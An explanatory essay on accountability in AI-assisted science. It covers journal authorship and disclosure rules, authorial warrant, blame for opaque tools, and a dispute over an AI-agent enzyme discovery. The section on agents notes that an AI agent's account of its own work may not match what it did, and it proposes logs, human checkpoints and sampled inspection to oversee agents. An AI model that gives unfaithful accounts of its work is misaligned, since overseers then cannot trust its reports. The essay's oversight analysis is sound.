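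Heidari and Mohseni therefore want institutions to change what they reward. Universities could judge applicants on a few works they choose and can defend, and credit them for training students. Funders could pay for the time this takes, and journals could limit how many papers each author submits. These changes would help, but scientists have been calling for an end to counting papers since at least 2012, before AI made papers so easy to produce. Companies that build AI also don't have to follow the scientific community's norms, even if some of their researchers do.

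Competition makes some recommendations harder to follow than others. A laboratory can write down a prediction in an afternoon, and doing so may save it from publishing an embarrassing mistake. It has much less to gain from training a beginner who will soon leave for another laboratory. Laboratories are therefore least likely to follow the recommendation to train beginners unless they get outside money.

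### An exception for emergencies

Heidari and Mohseni propose an exception for research so urgent that people shouldn't take the time to understand it as it proceeds. During a deadly epidemic, for example, health authorities might let AI systems design antiviral drugs, run the experiments and interpret the results. The four conditions are exceptional stakes, a democratic decision by the people affected or their representatives, disclosure, and priority for explaining the results afterwards. A doctor doesn't need this exception to use a drug that nobody understands, if it has passed clinical trials.

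In such a case, only the first part of the test, on understanding, no longer applies. People would still decide which disease to work on, what risks volunteers may take and who receives the drug first. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people will sacrifice understanding for speed in emergencies anyway, and that an official exception would open such decisions to review.

The conditions may be difficult to meet when they matter most. A democratic decision can take months, whereas an epidemic may require one within days, so legislatures would probably have to decide in advance who can declare an emergency. The stakes are always exceptional for somebody with a fatal disease, so most cancer research could qualify without a stricter definition. The conditions include no time limit, so an emergency arrangement could become permanent. Funders may also lose interest in explaining a drug that works once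 the danger has passed, unless they set the money aside at the start.

The tumour laboratory couldn't declare such an exception itself, no matter how many of its patients relapse. It could ask the health authorities for one, but they would have little reason to agree, because a clinical trial could test a different treatment for the fifth group while the laboratory keeps looking for the cause.

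## How can scientists be made to answer for conclusions drawn with opaque models?

If the tumour laboratory publishes before it finds the cause of the relapses, the scientists who sign the paper won't be able to explain why a given tumour belongs to the fifth group. Editors have long had rules about what authors commit to by signing a paper, and since ChatGPT appeared they have extended those rules to AI.

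### What authors have to do now

In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, which many medical journals follow. According to *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots, and authors should describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper. An AI tool can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People are responsible for everything they submit, and editors may sometimes treat a failure to disclose as misconduct. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, reviewers and editors should also name their tools and say what they used them for.

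The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, ruled out AI authors in February 2023, partly because an AI tool isn't a legal entity and so can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). COPE's disclosure rule also covers tools that authors use to collect or analyse data, and authors are "fully responsible" even for the parts of a manuscript that a tool produced.

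The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth edition, aren't binding. They apply existing principles of research integrity to AI without adding requirements. Under the guidelines, researchers should first consider whether AI is the right tool for a task. Researchers remain accountable for the results, and so do their institutions, which the editors' rules for authors don't mention. The Commission's notice about the October edition, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), calls it the most comprehensive update so far, with new guidance on AI agents and fuller guidance on peer review and funding proposals.

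The tumour laboratory could easily satisfy all these rules without helping a referee understand why one patient's tumour was in the fifth group. It would describe its network in the methods section, as it would have done anyway, name the language model that helped with the code, and list four human authors.

Some recent proposals require more. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) says that these scientists must oversee the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and address questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026), which computer scientists published in November, sets a similar standard. It says that researchers must be able to give reasons for their claims, weigh the evidence for them, explain how they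 reached them and defend them, all of which an author who discloses the use of a tool may still be unable to do.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) distinguishes two ways of handing work to a model. In *routine delegation*, the model does something that doesn't normally affect the substance of an author's judgement, such as formatting or correcting the language. In *cognitive delegation*, the author uses the model's output to choose a hypothesis or method, interpret data, or decide which sources to believe.

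The same request can be routine or can supply evidence for a claim, depending on how the researcher uses the answer. Suppose the tumour laboratory's statistician asks a language model for papers about relapse after chemotherapy. The delegation is routine if the statistician reads each paper and also searches a medical database. But if the statistician treats the list as complete and writes that nobody has reported such a group before, the model has supplied the evidence for that claim. In both cases, the team would disclose that it used a language model to find references.

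Mirończuk allows authors to delegate cognitive work to a model as long as they keep *authorial warrant*, the capacity to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. In practice, authors meet this standard if they can reconstruct the reasoning by identifying the evidence, explaining the steps, and saying where their own judgement confirmed or overrode the model. They don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch, but they can't treat the model's output as sufficient justification.

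Mirończuk writes about generative models, but the test works equally well for the tumour network. It gives different results for three claims the laboratory might make.

- *Patients whom the network places in the fifth group relapse more often.* The statistician can reconstruct this from the patient records, without knowing anything about the network's weights.
- *This patient's tumour belongs to the fifth group.* The team can only reply that the network put it there, which treats the output as sufficient.
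- *The fifth group is a distinct subtype.* The oncologist would need to say what its tumours have in common, and can't.

The laboratory can therefore justify only a narrower claim than the one it hoped to publish. It could keep the opaque network and still justify everything in its paper if it worded the paper carefully enough.

Many authors don't follow the existing disclosure rules. Mirończuk reports that He and Bu (2026) found AI policies at roughly 70% of the journals they analysed, but only about 0.1% of the full papers they examined from 2023 onwards explicitly disclosed AI use. That share rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

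These figures don't show how many authors broke a rule, because many didn't use AI or used it in ways their journal didn't ask about. If one paper in five involved AI use that should be disclosed, a disclosure rate of 0.1% would mean that about one such author in 200 disclosed it. If only one paper in 50 did, the share would be about one in 20. Some authors may have disclosed their AI use to the editor in a cover letter, which readers never see. Still, statistical signs in the text suggested far more AI use than authors declared.

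Authors may have reasons not to disclose that they used a language model. Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment in which Paweł Niszczota and Paul Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project. Participants trusted the researcher less for delegating to a language model rather than a doctoral student, and they expected the work to be less accurate. The participants weren't scientists, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the output. If an author discloses only which tool they used, readers don't know whether the author checked its output either.

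In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that others can check which choices AI shaped. In the tumour laboratory, the oncologist might record that an agent ranked 40 possible studies, that she chose the ninth because patients cared most about it, and that she rejected the first because it needed tissue the hospitals didn't have. She could still invent the reasons, but she would have to do so before she knew which ones would look good.

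### Answering for part of a paper

A common argument against AI authors is that they can't answer for a paper. The philosopher Neil Levy objected in 2025 that in large collaborations, often no human author can either. In 2015, two teams of physicists combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors, presumably none of whom could defend every part of it. According to Mirończuk, Levy concludes that this inability isn't enough to exclude AI from authorship. One solution he considers is local responsibility, which requires authors to answer only for their own contributions.

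Mirończuk adopts this solution and requires each claim to have its own warrant. In the tumour laboratory, the computer scientist would answer for the training and testing, the pathologist for the four familiar diagnoses and the statistician for the relapse rates. This division shows which claims nobody can answer for, since no member of the team can explain why a tumour is in the fifth group or what the commercial program does when it cleans the gene measurements.

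When each author answers only for their own part of a paper, errors between the parts can be missed. Suppose the computer scientist accidentally swapped groups three and five when exporting the results. The statistician takes the groups as given and the pathologist doesn't read code, so each could defend their own part even though the paper reported relapse rates for the wrong groups. Somebody has to answer for how the parts fit together. ICMJE's general criteria for authorship already include something like this, since every author agrees to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, even if they can't answer those questions themselves.

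That duty also provides a better reason for excluding AI than the one Mirończuk gives. A model can't promise to investigate a complaint three years after publication, and nobody can sanction it if it doesn't. Mirończuk instead argues that a model can't hold warrant even locally, because it can't understand, justify or defend claims. That is hard to maintain when models can prove difficult theorems and reply to objections.

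### Blame without control

A rule that makes somebody responsible for every result may be unfair to that person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the nearest human operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company that built it.

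One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was closed, and they received much of the blame.

If an oncologist has to approve 200 analyses a week but has time to judge only 80, a rule that every analysis must carry her name would make her take the blame for the other 120 without giving her any more control over them. The institution that set her workload should bear some of that blame. It would be fairer to put people's names only on work they had the time, access and authority to reject.

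How much blame a model's developer should bear depends on what it knew and could have changed. Suppose the maker of the commercial cleaning program changes how it adjusts samples, and this raises the relapse rate in the fifth group. The laboratory must correct its paper whoever is at fault, because readers rely on it. But the maker deserves most of the blame if it kept the change secret, and the laboratory does if it didn't read the maker's announcement. COPE's phrase "fully responsible" is reasonable as a duty to correct the paper, but as a rule about blame it would make researchers a crumple zone, blamed even for changes they couldn't have known about.

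Developers also control much of the information scientists need to answer for their results, so it seems fair to expect developers to keep old versions available, announce changes, say whether their training data overlap with common test sets, and report known faults. Medical editors already have a comparable rule about data. According to the annotated recommendations from ICMJE (2026), when academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to participate in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. There is no such rule about access to a company's model.

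Journals can't discipline the company that supplies a model the way they can discipline an author, and these companies often disclaim liability in their terms of use. But editors could refuse papers whose central result depends on a model with no fixed version. If enough editors did, companies that wanted scientists as customers would have a reason to provide fixed versions.

### Agents that nobody can punish

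*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that peer review, contribution statements and earlier reforms all assumed that reasoning came from someone who could be held accountable for it, which is not true of AI agents. Scientists can't fully explain their own reasoning either, but their colleagues accept what they say partly because a scientist would lose their reputation if their claims often proved wrong, could lose their job for misconduct, and has to respond to follow-up questions. An agent has no reputation or job to lose, and although it can answer questions, its answers may not reflect how it reached its result.

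Mo wants to use detailed records to hold AI agents accountable, as reputation and sanctions do for people. Software would log an agent's actions as it worked and link each conclusion to the data and experiments behind it. If somebody later found an error in the data, the system would flag everything that depended on those data. The agent would also have to stop at set points until a person had reviewed its work, for example before it moved from exploring ideas to testing one, or when its results looked unusual.

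The argument is sound about agents but leaves out the people who use them. The oncologist who publishes an agent's analysis still has a reputation, and her colleagues can still question her. Their sanctions have less effect, though, because she may not know what the agent did over three days. If a log records which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, she has no excuse for not knowing, even though the log doesn't make the agent afraid of being caught. The log is also better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

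Mo also calculates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The calculation assumes that the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, while people's capacity to check stays the same. But longer tasks don't always take longer to check. For example, a computer can take minutes to check a formal proof that a person would need months to read. The estimate is more relevant to biology, where a check may require months of experiments.

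Since people can't inspect everything, Mo suggests automatic checks for all results, human inspection of random samples and anything suspicious, and a full review of claims with high stakes. In one of Mo's examples, an agent proposes 10,000 variants of a compound, and 1% of them exploit an error in the data instead of a biological mechanism. If a person inspects n variants chosen at random and can recognise the fault, the chance of finding at least one bad variant is about

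1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 100 inspections, the chance of finding at least one bad variant is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that something is wrong. But someone who inspects 300 variants will find only about three of the 100 bad ones. They must find the cause to remove the rest.

Mo acknowledges that detailed logging costs money, may expose private data and could disadvantage poorer laboratories. It might also discourage people from trying unpromising ideas if they expect others to judge every failed attempt.

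### What each working practice can catch

Editors and universities can choose among several practices that make authors easier to question. Each exposes a different kind of failure.

| Practice | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling each finding | A claim to understanding that the authors can't support | An explanation that the authors wrongly believe |
| Reporting checklist | Data leakage, unsuitable test patients | A shortcut that works at every hospital tested |
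| Logs and fixed versions | Discarded experiments, altered data, a changed model | The reasons for a network's output |
| Questioning without AI | An author who signed without understanding | A flaw that no questioner thinks of |
| Named reviewer | An argument that outsiders can't follow | Whatever the authors left out |

Heidari and Mohseni's labelling rule requires researchers who report a result found by AI to say whether anyone can explain why it holds. A second rule requires them to disclose when an argument relies on a finding nobody understands. For example, researchers who recruit patients from the fifth group for a drug trial would state that nobody knows what those patients' tumours have in common. Without this rule, a doctor who read only the trial report might mistake the group for an established subtype.

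Anyone can test a label by asking the author to explain a result marked as understood, whereas nobody can check a statement that the author formed an interpretation before consulting a model. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to separate core references, which the authors have read and understood, from those they only skimmed. A referee could check this by asking about a core reference.

Checklists prompt authors to report things they might forget or prefer to leave out. DOME, a 2021 checklist by Ian Walsh and colleagues for supervised machine learning in biology, covers a study's data, optimisation, model and evaluation. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, has 32 questions for studies in any science that use machine learning. If the tumour laboratory used data from all 3,000 patients to choose the genes for its 50-gene test, a question about whether the training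 and test data were independent should expose the leakage. DOME is less suited to the discovery of the fifth group, because the network that found it had no correct answers to learn from. A checklist also can't stop an author from answering carelessly.

For work with agents, Mo wants papers to give the model's name and version, the date of access, its instructions and its settings. If the same request can produce different results, researchers should repeat it and report how much the results vary. Scientists seem to want similar information. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether the results can be reproduced. Because its logs would contain patients' records, the tumour laboratory would have to keep them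 private and let independent reviewers inspect them on request.

Live questioning without AI is a more direct test of warrant than any document. Mirończuk suggests asking authors about their evidence, assumptions, choice of method and limitations, without expecting them to repeat every delegated step on the spot. Two colleagues from another department could ask the oncologist what result would have made her abandon the fifth group, or the statistician what happened to patients who moved away. For doctoral students, Heidari and Mohseni also recommend doing an analysis live and criticising an unfamiliar paper, because both are hard to rehearse. Mirończuk warns that nobody has tested how well this questioning measures warrant or how fair it is. A nervous author working in a second language might do badly despite understanding everything, while a confident one might hide gaps in their understanding.

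Heidari and Mohseni want every paper to have a named reviewer, who would also have to answer for the recommendation. They advise reviewers not to be swayed by fluent prose, and to tell the authors about anything they can't follow. A reviewer who had only pasted in a model's report would struggle if the editor asked for an explanation.

### A disputed discovery

The dispute over a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows why such records matter. The company said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

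Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

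Other biologists can test whether the enzymes exist, but the dispute is about where the finding came from. Nobody could have watched the whole search. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they did almost 20,000 hours of work. Claude's account of how it found the enzymes can't settle the dispute either, because it might not match what happened. Different people could answer for each possible explanation.

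| Possible explanation | Who could answer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams found the system independently | The people who ran each search | The agents' full logs and Copenhagen's dated notes |
| Claude learned of it from the team's conversations | Anthropic staff who prepare training data | A dated list of training data |
| Someone at Anthropic saw the conversations | Staff who control access to transcripts | Records of who opened them |
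| People steered the agents towards such enzymes | The people who instructed the agents | Every instruction before and during the search |

Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, people might have steered the agents because of something they read in a public paper, without ever seeing the Copenhagen team's work. The agents' instructions would be the most direct evidence about Mestre's own suspicion, and Anthropic could publish them without revealing anything about its users.

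The training data and access records are harder to publish because they may contain private information. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence and report only whether the Copenhagen team's conversations appear there. The auditor wouldn't need to check the training data if Anthropic finished training the model before the team shared its work. Anthropic could also give the same instructions to a version of Claude from before then. If the older version found the enzymes too, this would be good evidence that the agents hadn't needed the team's work. If it failed, that would prove little, since the older version might be less capable.

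Until outsiders can see such records, they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its staff and model had access to, and on Mestre's account of what his team had shared. Both accounts may be true. An ordinary disclosure that AI was used wouldn't help, because Anthropic announced from the start that Claude had done the search.

### A statement for the tumour laboratory

Heidari and Mohseni's account of their own use of AI is a good model for a disclosure. It is organised by task and includes details that many authors would leave out. Heidari reports that Claude added about 120 works to her initial list of 18 papers, and she links to a log of every search. She used Claude's summaries and the papers' abstracts to decide what to read, which Mirończuk would probably call cognitive delegation. She then checked every citation against its source. Claude also drafted the disclosure from a record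 of their sessions.

The tumour laboratory would also have to state which of its claims nobody can explain. Suppose the team has retrained the network several times and found the fifth group each time, and that, according to the hospitals' storage logs, late freezing was about equally common in all five groups. Suppose also that a language model wrote some of the code and suggested explanations. The statement could then read as follows, with the authors' names replacing the professions used here.

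1. We report that our network places some tumours in a fifth group, and that patients in this group were more likely to relapse within three years of standard chemotherapy. At a hospital whose data we did not use for training, 26 of 54 such patients relapsed (48%), compared with 120 of 546 others (22%). The difference is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 40.
2. We do not claim that the fifth group is a separate disease. Nobody can yet explain what its tumours have in common, or why the network places a particular tumour there. No other team has repeated our work.
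3. Anyone who uses this group to select patients for a study will be relying on a finding that nobody understands, and should say so. Doctors should not change a patient's treatment because of it.
4. We found no sign that late freezing produced the group. We could not examine the commercial program that cleaned our gene measurements, because its maker keeps the code secret. We have not tested the network on patients who had chemotherapy for an earlier cancer.
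5. The computer scientist answers for the training and testing of the network, the pathologist for the diagnoses of the four known subtypes, and the statistician for the relapse rates. The oncologist answers for the choice of question and for how the parts of the paper fit together. None of us can answer for the cleaning program. Two colleagues from outside the laboratory questioned each of us about our part, without AI.
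6. A language model wrote the code that compares relapse rates, and the statistician checked the results against the patient records. The model also suggested five explanations for the group. We rejected four of them, and our decision record gives the reasons. We are still testing the fifth.
7. We have published the code and the network's final weights, and recorded the version of every program we used. Independent reviewers can apply to examine the patient data and the full logs.
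8. If another team cannot find the group, or if we learn of a fault in the cleaning program, we will publish a notice within 30 days, even if we do not yet know what went wrong.

The present rules don't require a paper to disclose that its authors can't answer for one of the programs they used. Some editors might hesitate to publish a paper with that disclosure, but they would accept the same paper without it because they wouldn't know about the gap.
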